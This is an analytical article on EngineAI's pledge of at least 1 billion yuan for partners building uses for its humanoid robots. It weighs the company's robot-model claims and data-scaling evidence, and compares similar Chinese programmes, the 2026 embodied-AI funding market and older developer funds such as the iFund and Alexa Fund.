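To help robots handle unfamiliar work, Awaken combines a vision-language-action model with a world-action model, which both predicts how the scene will change and chooses the movement. AgiBot's Yao Maoqing told 陈存 and 杨鹏岳 that vision-language-action models have not learned general physical laws, so they perform worse as soon as the robot's body or surroundings change. A world-action model that can predict that a tall bottle will tip over might handle a bottle it has never seen. Unitree, Galaxea and AgiBot are also working on both types.

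The evidence does not yet clearly favour prediction. Xiaomi's model is of the first type, and in the simulated kitchens it did better on new combinations of steps than the world-action models in the comparison. That may be because the Xiaomi team had more or better data, and a combined design like Awaken could still prove better.

EngineAI's boldest claim for Awaken is that a robot needs only two hours of deployment and fine-tuning to exceed 98% success on long sequences of actions. For a ten-step sequence to succeed 98% of the time, each step must succeed about 99.8% of the time. The Xiaomi team trained its model on four new tasks with an average of nine hours of data each and reached a 75% success rate, with ten attempts per task. EngineAI's result would be far better than Xiaomi's if the tasks were similarly difficult, but 翁's report does not specify the tasks, the number of attempts or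 the length of the sequences.

Even if the claim is correct, it shows only that the robot can be retrained quickly, not that it can work in an unfamiliar place without retraining. Quick retraining could still be enough for many partners. If a technician could prepare a robot for a new site in two hours, the 100,000 yuan retraining cost in the earlier example would fall to a small installation charge. An independent team could test the claim by taking a T800 to several customers' sites, allowing two hours to prepare it at each, and publishing the results of every attempt.

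#### EngineAI-BFM

EngineAI has stronger evidence that its robots can walk than that they can handle objects. At the August conference, a T800 used its cameras to climb stairs and walk down slopes, and a PM01 patrolled through the crowd by itself. EngineAI published no failure rates for these demonstrations, but a crowded exhibition hall is a reasonable place to test whether a robot can avoid people.

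EngineAI-BFM, the whole-body movement model announced in November, belongs to S1. Its nearly 5,000 hours of training data cover five categories of human behaviour. Noitom Robotics has one of the largest public collections of high-precision motion capture, with 617.5 hours from 132 performers, according to eWeek's *Noitom Releases 617-Hour HiPHI Motion Dataset for Humanoid AI Research* (2026). EngineAI's collection is about eight times as large, though its recordings may be less precise.

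The model works on both the PM01 and the T800, which is a useful kind of generalisation. A new robot body has different weights, joint limits and motors, so EngineAI would otherwise have to develop each movement again. A partner might be able to move its software between the two robots with less work. But both are EngineAI's own humanoids, so this does not show that the model would work on another maker's robot. The model also cannot decide what to pick up, although it keeps the robot steady under a 35-kilogram load.

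Zhao's preference for guiding shoppers, patrolling and simple logistics makes sense because these jobs depend mostly on walking through changing surroundings. Partners that chose them would avoid much of the problem Wang described, but they would still compete with wheeled robots.

#### Awaken-HI

Awaken-HI, the other model announced in November, is EngineAI's main evidence that it can improve how robots handle tasks. It trains the model that controls the robot's actions directly on recordings of human movement. When EngineAI increased these recordings from 5,000 to 50,000 hours, the success rate in tests on real robots rose from 56.7% to 90%. The company also said the model had begun to show compositional generalisation, meaning it could combine skills in ways it had not practised.

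EngineAI has not published the list of tasks or the number of attempts, or said whether the objects and rooms were unfamiliar. The success rates of 56.7% and 90% would fit 17 and 27 successes in 30 attempts. Thirty is the smallest number of attempts that fits both rates, although 60 or 90 would fit too.

If EngineAI made 30 attempts with each version, chance is very unlikely to explain the whole improvement. But the better version's true success rate could be from about 74% to 97%. At the lower end, the robot would fail about one attempt in four. At the upper end, its success rate would be close to that of Xiaomi's nut-fastening robot.

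### How success grows with data

Guo and colleagues tested whether more data improves a robot's success in unfamiliar rooms, using about 20,000 of their more than 100,000 hours of recordings. People made the recordings in homes, shops, offices, factories and outdoors with handheld grippers fitted with sensors, without needing a robot. An AI model then described how the scene changed in each short clip, and the robot model learned to produce movements that would cause that change.

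In a second stage, the team trained the model on recordings, mostly from real robots, paired with the kind of instructions a person would give. This taught it to apply what it had learned from a handheld gripper to a robot's arms. The team then tested it on storing shoes, packing a bag, organising a table and tidying a sofa. The second-stage recordings included these four tasks, but not the rooms or objects used in the test.

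Without the handheld recordings, it succeeded 26% of the time. With 2,500 hours of them it reached 53%, and with 20,000 hours 75%. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours added six points. A larger model with the same 20,000 hours reached 79%, almost Wang's threshold, but Wang was thinking of tasks in general, and this result covers only four tasks that the researchers had chosen in advance.

Between 2,500 and 20,000 hours, the failure rate fell by about 19% with each doubling of the data. The table continues that trend.

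| Success in unfamiliar rooms | Hours of handheld recordings |
|---|---|
| 53% | 2,500 (measured) |
| 69% | 10,000 (measured) |
| 75% | 20,000 (measured) |
| 80% | about 40,000 |
| 90% | about 400,000 |
| 98% | about 80 million |

The last row is only an illustration, because it extends a trend seen over three doublings by another twelve. Better models and training methods could greatly reduce the hours needed. EngineAI's reported failure rate fell by 36% per doubling, and if that continued, Awaken-HI would reach 98% with about 600,000 hours. However, the two companies used different tasks, so EngineAI's faster improvement may have come from easier tests. In either case, high reliability in unfamiliar places takes far more data than moderate reliability.

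Wu and colleagues found a similar trend with a different kind of data: roughly 20,000 hours, all from people remotely controlling nine types of two-armed robot. As they increased the data from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, success on a sample of 25 tasks rose steadily, with no sign of levelling off. The trend was broadly the same on three types of robot.

| | Awaken-HI | Guo and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
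|---|---|---|---|
| Data they increased | Human whole-body movement, 5,000 to 50,000 hours | Handheld grippers, 0 to 20,000 hours | Remotely controlled robots, 3,000 to 20,000 hours |
| Result | Success rose from 56.7% to 90% | Success rose from 26% to 75% | Steady rise |
| Tasks in the test | Not published | 4 household tasks | 25 tabletop tasks |
| Unfamiliar to the robot | Not published | Rooms and objects | Positions of objects |

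Both groups compared their own models with the American model π0.5, so its scores give a rough idea of how much harder Wu's test was. After training on the new tasks, π0.5 succeeded 40% of the time in the Xiaomi team's test with limited data and 13% of the time in Wu's. Each group's own model scored higher than π0.5, as one might expect when developers choose the tests.

Neither experiment fully separates the effect of more data from the effect of more varied data. More hours of handheld recordings also meant more objects, people and probably rooms, so the improvement could come mainly from variety. This would matter a lot to EngineAI, because a robot at a partner's site can easily record thousands of hours with hardly any variety.

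Yao gave a much larger estimate, telling 陈存 and 杨鹏岳 that the industry may need about 100 million hours of data before robots can follow open-ended instructions out of the box and complete common tasks 70% to 80% of the time. His target is much broader than four household tasks, so it does not contradict the Xiaomi team's 75%.

EngineAI's pledge could not buy that much data from robots alone. If partners spent the whole 1 billion yuan on T800s at the starting price, they would have about 5,555 robots, which would need nine years to record 100 million hours at 2,000 hours a year each. A data company that Galaxea set up with two Beijing partners plans to collect less, with a million hours in 2026 and tens of millions in total within three years.

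### Whether partners' data would help more

The data loop is a reason to pay partners only if their data is in some way better than what EngineAI can get elsewhere. So far, the best improvements reported by EngineAI and the Xiaomi team both came from recordings of people. Christa describes Xiaomi's 100,000 hours of data as operational and connects it with the car factory, but Guo and colleagues collected it with handheld grippers rather than from robots at work.

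Handheld recording needs no expensive robot, and a person can record in a new kitchen every hour. Guo and colleagues criticise remotely controlled robots because their data is slow and costly to collect and tends to cover few tasks and places. Data from paid work could be even more repetitive. A robot at Xiaomi's station would repeat the same 76-second operation about 95,000 times in a year of 2,000 working hours. After the first few thousand repetitions, most recordings would help the model learn very little about the rest of the world.

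Variety can also come from other sources. The robot maker Galbot is relying on simulation data. Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, expects earphones and smart glasses to speed up data collection from people as they interact with the world. Yao is less hopeful about internet video, because much of it is entertainment that defies physics, and robots need recordings of real contact between objects.

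Data from partners' robots does have an advantage over recordings of people, because it comes from the right body. In Wu's comparison, a model from the chip company Nvidia did poorly on three of the four types of robot but matched π0.5 on the fourth, the Galaxea R1 Pro. Wu and colleagues attribute the match to the large amount of R1 Pro data in the Nvidia model's original training. Few organisations besides EngineAI and its partners are likely to record much data on a T800. EngineAI could collect such data itself, but it would then have to pay for the robots and operators without any income from the work.

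Operating data also includes failures. A person with a handheld gripper rarely drops a box the way a T800 would, and a recording of that person cannot show that the robot's hand stops a few millimetres short of the handle. Wang mentioned this weakness in August. Records of such errors, with a worker's corrections, would probably be the most valuable data a partner could send back. They would help most with the same job on the same robot, where raising the success rate from 90% to 98% can decide whether a customer keeps the robot.

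Partners' data is therefore likely to be better than other data for making a T800 reliable at a known job, but less useful per hour for teaching it unfamiliar ones. EngineAI could partly make up for this by choosing partners with very different sites and collecting a little data from each. If it backed 200 partners and each contributed 100 hours from one site, it would have 20,000 hours, the amount on which the Xiaomi team's model reached 75%. But Xiaomi's full collection covers more than 1,700 settings, over eight times as many. To match that variety, EngineAI would have to record at eight or nine customers' sites per partner, with permission from both the partner and the customers.

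## How similar pledges have turned out

EngineAI was at least the fifth Chinese robot company in 15 months to announce a programme for partners. The table lists the main programmes. Most of the terms come from 第一财经, and several launch dates from *宇树杀入VC* (杨, 2026).

| Programme | Announced | Sum and period | Outside funder | Support | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot, Venture A | August 2025 | No sum; 50 projects in three years | None named | Investment | More than 20 companies by spring 2026 |
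| AgiBot, Yuansheng plan | April 2026 | Over 2 billion yuan in five years, the first 100 million in 2026 | None named | Research money, training, payments to partners | Spending not published |
| Galaxea, Xingtu | June 2026 | 1 billion yuan in five years | Cathay Capital | Investment, technology, industry contacts | Spending not published |
| Unitree, Yuchuang | September 2026 | "Cooperation" worth several billion yuan in five years | None named | Capital, robots, tools, help with production | More than 200 applications |
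| Qiyuan | September 2026 | 1 billion yuan in five years | None named | Developer tools, university laboratories | 1,000 developers already taking part |
| Unitree and HongShan | October 2026 | Not published | HongShan | Early investment, engineering advice | None yet |
| EngineAI | November 2026 | At least 1 billion yuan, no period | Henan Investment Group, Yuanhe Chenkun and others | Investment, robots, engineers, data | None yet |

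The four published totals add up to about 5 billion yuan, most of it spread over five years. Embodied AI companies raised twice that from investors in October 2026 alone, so the makers' programmes are a small part of the industry's funding even if they pay out in full.

The outside funder is usually an existing shareholder in the maker. HongShan first invested in Unitree in 2019, Cathay Capital already owned part of Galaxea, and Henan Investment Group owns part of EngineAI. AgiBot also has an early-stage fund, not listed in the table, with Hillhouse, which led AgiBot's seed round. These investors know the maker well, but they also gain when the partners' work raises the maker's value. Yuanhe Chenkun, which has no known stake in EngineAI, is an exception.

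### AgiBot's record

AgiBot is the only one of these companies with a record long enough to examine, though some of its investments are older than the programme. Chairman Deng Taihua said in April 2026 that AgiBot had backed more than 20 companies over the previous year and a half, so his count begins in late 2024. 杨 dates Venture A itself to 2024, which may explain the difference.

沈 (2026), in *宇树跟红杉都不想自己“努力”了？*, found AgiBot among the investors in 47 funding rounds between August 2024 and October 2026. The number of companies is probably lower, because a company that AgiBot funded twice would count twice. AgiBot still invested in many companies, without first announcing how much it would spend.

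Most of them make things that AgiBot needs, such as sensors, chips, robot hands and training data. One, the chip designer Huixi, reportedly supplied about a fifth of the world's high-powered robot chips in the first half of 2026, second only to Nvidia. AgiBot was one of the investors in a funding round of more than 800 million yuan for Huixi that February, so it deserves only a small part of the credit. EngineAI's pledge is mainly for companies that develop uses for robots. These companies have to find customers such as shops, whereas a chip designer can sell to every robot maker in China. AgiBot's success with suppliers is therefore weak evidence that EngineAI will succeed with developers.

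Deng also said that the valuations of AgiBot's companies had grown 17-fold a year on average. The figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a company whose valuation quadruples in six months is growing at an annualised rate of 16-fold. 沈 mentions a leading robot company whose valuation grew slightly faster than that from the late summer of 2025. The average could also be high even if most of the companies had not grown. If 19 companies stayed at the same value and one grew 321-fold, the average would be 17-fold. Deng was speaking near the top of the market, and AgiBot would have made money only on shares it had sold.

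The Yuansheng plan is closer to EngineAI's pledge. Counterpoint Research's *AGIBOT is at the Forefront of Unlocking Embodied Intelligence’s Trillion-dollar Potential* (2026) describes the first year's money as 2% of AgiBot's 2026 revenue, or more than $14 million. For 2% to equal 100 million yuan, AgiBot would need 5 billion yuan of revenue in 2026, about four and a half times the 2025 figure. At the same rate, spending 2 billion yuan over five years would require total revenue of 100 billion yuan. The plan therefore rests partly on a sales forecast, and if sales fall short, AgiBot will have to spend a larger share of its revenue or break its promise.

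AgiBot has at least published a scale of payments. According to 证券时报's *智元发布“元苼生态发展计划” 先行落地1亿元资金共建具身智能生态*, a partner can earn up to 1 million yuan for one use case, paid in stages as the use case passes a trial, completes a first project and expands. Once the project's volume exceeds 20 million yuan, AgiBot also offers sales leads and a joint laboratory. The first group had just over 30 places, so AgiBot would pay little more than 30 million yuan if every partner earned the maximum.

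These payments limit what AgiBot spends on uses that fail. But the team in the earlier example spent the same amount, a million yuan, preparing a T800 for a single type of factory, and it would have had to spend most of that before earning the later payments. An equity investment of the kind Zhao Tongyang described would provide the money sooner, but the investors would lose more if nobody bought the result.

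### What the other makers have promised

Unitree's figure of several billion yuan estimates the value of its "cooperation" with partners, which could include robots they buy from Unitree as well as money they receive, so it is not comparable with a sum for investment. Founder Wang Xingxing reported more than 200 applications in just over a month and hopes to develop at least 200 companies in five years. Applying is easy, so the number of applications shows interest in Unitree's help but not the quality of the projects.

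Unitree and HongShan gave even fewer details. They published five principles, including quick decisions and not interfering with founders, but Yang noted that they had not disclosed the amount, who would invest it or how they would choose companies. HongShan has good reason to try again with Unitree's engineers. It first invested 15 million yuan in Unitree when the company was almost out of money, and it owned about 7% by the time Unitree listed. That stake would have been worth roughly 20 billion yuan at the end of November 2026.

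Galaxea's pledge is the easiest to break down into individual investments. The company wants to back 100 early projects with 1 billion yuan, an average of 10 million yuan each. That would support a small team for perhaps a year or two, but would not pay for a fleet of robots.

Qiyuan belongs to Swancor, a listed materials company that AgiBot bought, so its pledge is not independent of AgiBot's. 中华网 reported that Qiyuan expects to attract 100,000 developers. If they shared the billion yuan equally, each would get 2,000 yuan a year. Most will presumably receive free tools and a chance to sell their work, which may be enough for hobbyists.

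### Why the programmes came close together

AgiBot and Galaxea made their pledges between April and June, when robot companies were raising money at record speed and partners' shares were expensive. They probably did so partly because they had so much cash to use. Some investors and journalists attribute the programmes to the fall in start-ups' valuations in autumn 2026, but that came too late to explain these earlier pledges.

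Competition is a better explanation for the group as a whole. People in the industry told 第一财经 that the makers were securing positions for later. They pointed to Nvidia, whose software tools have kept developers using its chips. The timing in October fits this account. Unitree and HongShan announced their initiative, and the next day AgiBot announced that it was widening Venture A to AI infrastructure, space and life sciences.

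In June 2026, the industry ministry and the body that oversees state-owned companies launched a campaign to find more than a hundred valuable uses for humanoids and similar robots by the end of the year, according to a notice on 证券时报's site. Robot makers that want to take part need partners who know factories, hospitals or shops.

Another reason by the autumn was that start-ups could no longer count on private investors. 沈 suggests that Unitree also wanted to pass some of its rising costs and risks to others. This is plausible for parts and software that Unitree would otherwise have to develop itself, though investing in start-ups costs money for several years before it saves any.

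### The funding market in 2026

Investors put 43.8 billion yuan into the core of China's embodied AI industry in the first half of 2026, according to 陈存 and 杨鹏岳. More than half went to companies focused on robot "brains", the models used to interpret a scene and choose actions. Companies that mainly make robot bodies received 12.8%, or about 5.6 billion yuan. Broader counts of the industry give totals of 93.5 billion and 109.2 billion yuan for the same six months, so figures are comparable only within the same count.

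The preference for software over hardware stems from robots' difficulty with unfamiliar tasks. Even hardware makers have shifted their spending toward software. Unitree set aside 48% of the money from its share sale, more than 2 billion yuan, for models and algorithms.

TARS, a start-up about two years old, raised $455 million in April, then the largest single funding round in the Chinese industry. LimX Dynamics raised nearly $200 million in July at a valuation of 15 billion yuan. In August, XPeng's robotics business agreed to raise more than $900 million at a valuation above $6.3 billion, according to TechNode's *XPeng’s robotics unit raises over $900m at a $6.3bn valuation* (2026). The number of Chinese embodied AI companies valued at 10 billion yuan or more rose from three in 2025 to 25 by August 2026, according to 黎 (2026), in *6折具身老股，没人接*.

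The market then cooled quickly. The deal counts and totals below come from 沈.

| Month in 2026 | Deals | Total raised | Average deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 55 | 30.9 billion yuan | 562 million yuan |
| September | 60 | 11.0 billion yuan | 184 million yuan |
| October | 33 | 10.1 billion yuan | 306 million yuan |

Between June and September the number of deals rose slightly while the total invested fell by 64%, so the very large rounds had disappeared. In October the total hardly changed, but the number of deals almost halved. The October change was worse for small companies, including the kind of developer EngineAI hopes to attract.

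Funding in October had fallen from an exceptional peak but was still high by the standards of 2025. 沈's figures imply that companies raised about 33 billion yuan that year, or 2.7 billion a month. Unless the two counts differ a lot in what they include, October's total was more than three times that monthly average.

Low sales help explain why investors became nervous. 黎 reports that embodied AI companies won tenders worth 1.72 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. They raised 93.5 billion yuan by the broader count, or about 54 yuan for every yuan of tenders. Tenders exclude most private sales, so the true ratio of investment to sales is lower, but it would still be high if private buyers had spent ten times as much.

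黎 also reports that many funds dating from 2018 to 2021 are reaching the end of their terms, and their investors want cash back. State-owned investors now make up 54% of investors in venture funds, down from 80%, and have moved towards later rounds. EngineAI's named backers are state-owned and most of its partners will be young, so the pledge goes against both trends. If the funds keep to the pledge, it will be more valuable to partners than it would have been in June.

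### Unitree's listing

Unitree's shares began trading in Shanghai on 19 August 2026, and their price soon varied widely. Before then, investors had no mainland share price for a humanoid maker to compare with the valuations they were paying for private ones.

| Date | Price per share | |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August | 150.80 yuan | Issue price |
| 19 August | 1,100 yuan | Opening price |
| 19 August | 845 yuan | Close |
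| 18 September | 514.98 yuan | Close |
| 15 October | 404.03 yuan | Low during the day |
| 10 November | 809 yuan | High during the day |
| 23 November | 651.89 yuan | During trading |
| 30 November | 818.25 yuan | During trading |

The August and September prices are from 董 and 任 (2026), *宇树科技上市满月，市值蒸发超2300亿元*. The October low and November high are from 东方财富网's *404.03元→809元！宇树科技18个交易日股价翻倍 市值重回3000亿元* (2026). The last two prices are from 卢 (2026), *持续拉升，宇树科技涨超10%，市值超2600亿元*, and 东方财富网's *宇树科技差0.03元翻绿！股价午后快速回落* (2026).

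Unitree's share price swung too widely to be a reliable measure of the industry. By mid-October, a buyer at the opening price had lost more than 60%. By the end of November, the shares had doubled from their low and were 3% below their first close.

Unitree's business changed much less than its share price. Revenue grew by 70% in the third quarter to 665 million yuan, while profit fell by 17% to 113 million as the company spent more on research and sales. Inventories rose sharply, from 367 million yuan at the end of 2025 to 1.02 billion in September, though a fast-growing company does need more parts and finished robots in stock. Rental prices for its basic G1 humanoid had fallen below 2,000 yuan a day.

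Very little of Unitree's share price depends on current profits. On 26 August, at 591.53 yuan a share, the company was worth about 877 times its annual profit, compared with an industry average of 39 (Ma, 2026, *Unitree sheds over 200b yuan in first trading week*). Buyers were paying for growth many years away, so a small change in their expectations could move the price sharply.

Other makers have found it harder to follow Unitree onto the stock market. Mainland regulators reportedly took a stricter approach, and Hong Kong's exchange plans to consult in the first half of 2027 on changing the rules that have made it easier for specialist technology companies without profits to list, according to 周 (2026) in *“别纠结估值，赶紧拿钱”*. Investors ordered more than 3,800 times the shares available to the public in Mech-Mind's Hong Kong offer, but the price still fell below the offer price when trading began.

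AgiBot's Hong Kong listing has slipped beyond 2026. 钛媒体's *具身新王不好当* (2026) reports that the company was instead seeking 1 billion to 1.5 billion yuan from private investors at a valuation of about 50 billion yuan. Companies that expected to list soon must now make their cash last longer, and partner programmes are among the easier costs to postpone.

### Whether partners have become cheap

Wang Han of Yaolin Capital said one reason for leading makers to invest now is that shares are cheaper. Before August, shareholders in leading robot companies could sell their shares at about 90% of the latest valuation. By late October most asked for 65% to 80%, and few found buyers, according to 证券时报's *具身智能投资走向理性 真实订单成资本最大考量* (2026).

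A price lower than June's can still be high. 钛媒体's *220亿机器人明星项目，打五折卖不出去* describes an investor who bought into a start-up early in 2026 at a valuation of 3 billion yuan. By October the company valued itself at 22 billion. The investor offered to sell at a valuation of 12 billion, which was just over half the company's figure but four times the valuation at purchase, and nobody accepted.

The larger problem with Wang's argument is that the best-documented discounts are on existing shares in leading companies. When a robot maker buys these shares, the money goes to the selling shareholder, and the start-up gets no cash to hire engineers or buy robots. If EngineAI and its funds spent their billion yuan this way, they could own parts of many companies without paying for any new uses for robots.

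New shares have become cheaper too, but companies can hide this. 黎 describes a Shenzhen company valued at 4 billion yuan that wanted to raise money at a valuation of 8 billion. It priced its new shares at the 8 billion valuation but sold them together with cheaper existing ones, which brought the real valuation down to about 6 billion. An investor who spent half their money on new shares at full price and half on existing shares at a 40% discount would have paid an average price equivalent to a 6 billion valuation, and the company would have received only half of the money.

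Investors gave two estimates of how far prices have fallen in new funding rounds: a third to a half, and a half to two thirds. At the lower price, the same investment buys a larger share of a small developer but gives the developer no more money to spend than before.

Whether the maker gains depends on how it finances the purchase. A maker that raised cash before share prices fell, as Unitree did in August and EngineAI did in April, can now buy more with it. But a private maker's own shares have probably fallen too. If it has to sell them at half the old price to buy a partner's at half the old price, it gains nothing.

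None of the published investments by AgiBot, Unitree or Galaxea is known to have been made at a discount. Wang's argument is reasonable for companies with cash, but so far there is no published evidence that these makers have taken the opportunity he describes.

### The iFund, the Apollo Fund and the Alexa Fund

The Chinese robot programmes are too recent to show whether partners become lasting businesses. Three older funds had more time. Each began with a pledge of a large, round sum for companies building on someone else's new technology.

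| | iFund | Alexa Fund | Apollo Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | March 2008 | June 2015 | September 2017 |
| Technology | Apple's iPhone | Amazon's voice assistant | Baidu's self-driving software |
| Sum | $100 million, later $200 million | Up to $100 million, later $200 million | 10 billion yuan in three years |
| Main investor | Kleiner Perkins | Amazon | Baidu |
| Amount invested | Probably most of the first $100 million | No published total | No published total |

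#### The iFund

Kleiner Perkins, a Californian venture capital firm, supplied the money for the iFund, and Apple offered advice. Kleiner backed about 14 companies in two years and doubled the fund to $200 million when the iPad came out. It does not appear to have published a full account of its investments, but it would have had little reason to add more money if it had struggled to spend the first $100 million.

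Some of the investments paid off. The Japanese company DeNA agreed in 2010 to buy the games developer ngmoco for up to $400 million, though DeNA closed its Western games studios six years later. Shazam, which identifies music, lasted longer, and Apple bought it in 2018, reportedly for about $400 million. But Shazam had started in Britain years before the iPhone, so the iFund only helped it grow.

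Users' spending explains more of the later growth in iPhone apps than Kleiner's money does. Apple had already sold several million iPhones when the fund began, and it opened the App Store that July. By June 2010 Apple had paid developers $1 billion from app sales, ten times the size of the original iFund. Rovio, the developer of Angry Birds, and Instagram both succeeded without the fund.

EngineAI's pledge resembles the iFund in that outside investors supply the money and the maker supplies technical help, but the markets are very different. An iPhone developer could quickly sell the same program to millions of people, with Apple collecting the payments, whereas a T800 developer has to visit each customer. The number of T800s in use is unknown.

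#### The Apollo Fund

Baidu, the Chinese search company, planned to use its Apollo Fund for 100 self-driving projects in three years. A few months earlier, it had begun giving away its Apollo driving software for carmakers, parts suppliers and developers to build on. This is closely comparable to EngineAI's pledge because both involve Chinese companies, machines that have to work safely around people, and partners who adapt a shared technology to particular jobs.

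The result is hard to measure because Baidu appears never to have published a list of the 100 projects or the total it invested. It did invest in companies in the field, including the laser-sensor maker Hesai in 2018 and the electric-car maker WM Motor, but it is unclear how much of this money counted towards the fund. The same difficulty could arise with Huirong's investments in Henan.

Baidu backed both Hesai and WM Motor. Hesai became a lasting business and listed on Nasdaq in 2023. It grew mainly by selling sensors to carmakers for driver assistance, which people could buy long before cars drove themselves. WM Motor ran out of money and sought court protection from its creditors, also in 2023. Baidu's money alone therefore cannot explain the difference.

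The best-known business to come out of Apollo is Baidu's own robotaxi service, Apollo Go, which had provided more than 17 million rides by November 2025. Baidu itself paid for years of testing before the service had many paying passengers. A partner with three years of funding could not have waited that long. EngineAI's partners could also run out of money before their robots become reliable, although carrying boxes inside one warehouse is easier than driving in city traffic.

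#### The Alexa Fund

Amazon started its fund in the same week that its Echo speaker went on general sale in the United States. It offered money to companies that made devices or services for Alexa, the speaker's voice assistant. Amazon has named many of the companies it backed but apparently not the total it invested. Because it promised "up to" $100 million, it could invest much less without breaking its promise. Zhao said "at least" 1 billion yuan, so EngineAI would break its pledge by providing less, though confirming this would require someone to add up the support.

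Two of the companies did very well. Amazon bought the video doorbell maker Ring in 2018 for more than $800 million, and the power equipment company Generac later agreed to pay up to $770 million for the thermostat maker ecobee. Both companies' products were useful without Alexa. The fund also backed Embodied, a Californian company that made a small companion robot for children. Embodied announced in December 2024 that it was closing after a new funding round fell through.

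Companies that depended on Alexa itself had less success. By 2019 developers had published more than 100,000 voice applications, and by 2023 Amazon had sold more than 500 million devices with Alexa. Yet most owners used the devices for music, timers and the weather, which Amazon already provided, and few voice applications became substantial businesses. In 2024 Amazon stopped paying rewards to developers of popular applications.

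Alexa had a vast number of users, but few of them paid for other companies' applications. This weakens the simplest lesson of the iFund, that developers will prosper once enough people own the machine. Unitree's and AgiBot's larger fleets may likewise be worth less to a developer than they seem if most of the robots perform at events or stay in laboratories. EngineAI's partners could do better with a few hundred T800s in warehouses whose owners pay monthly for the work.
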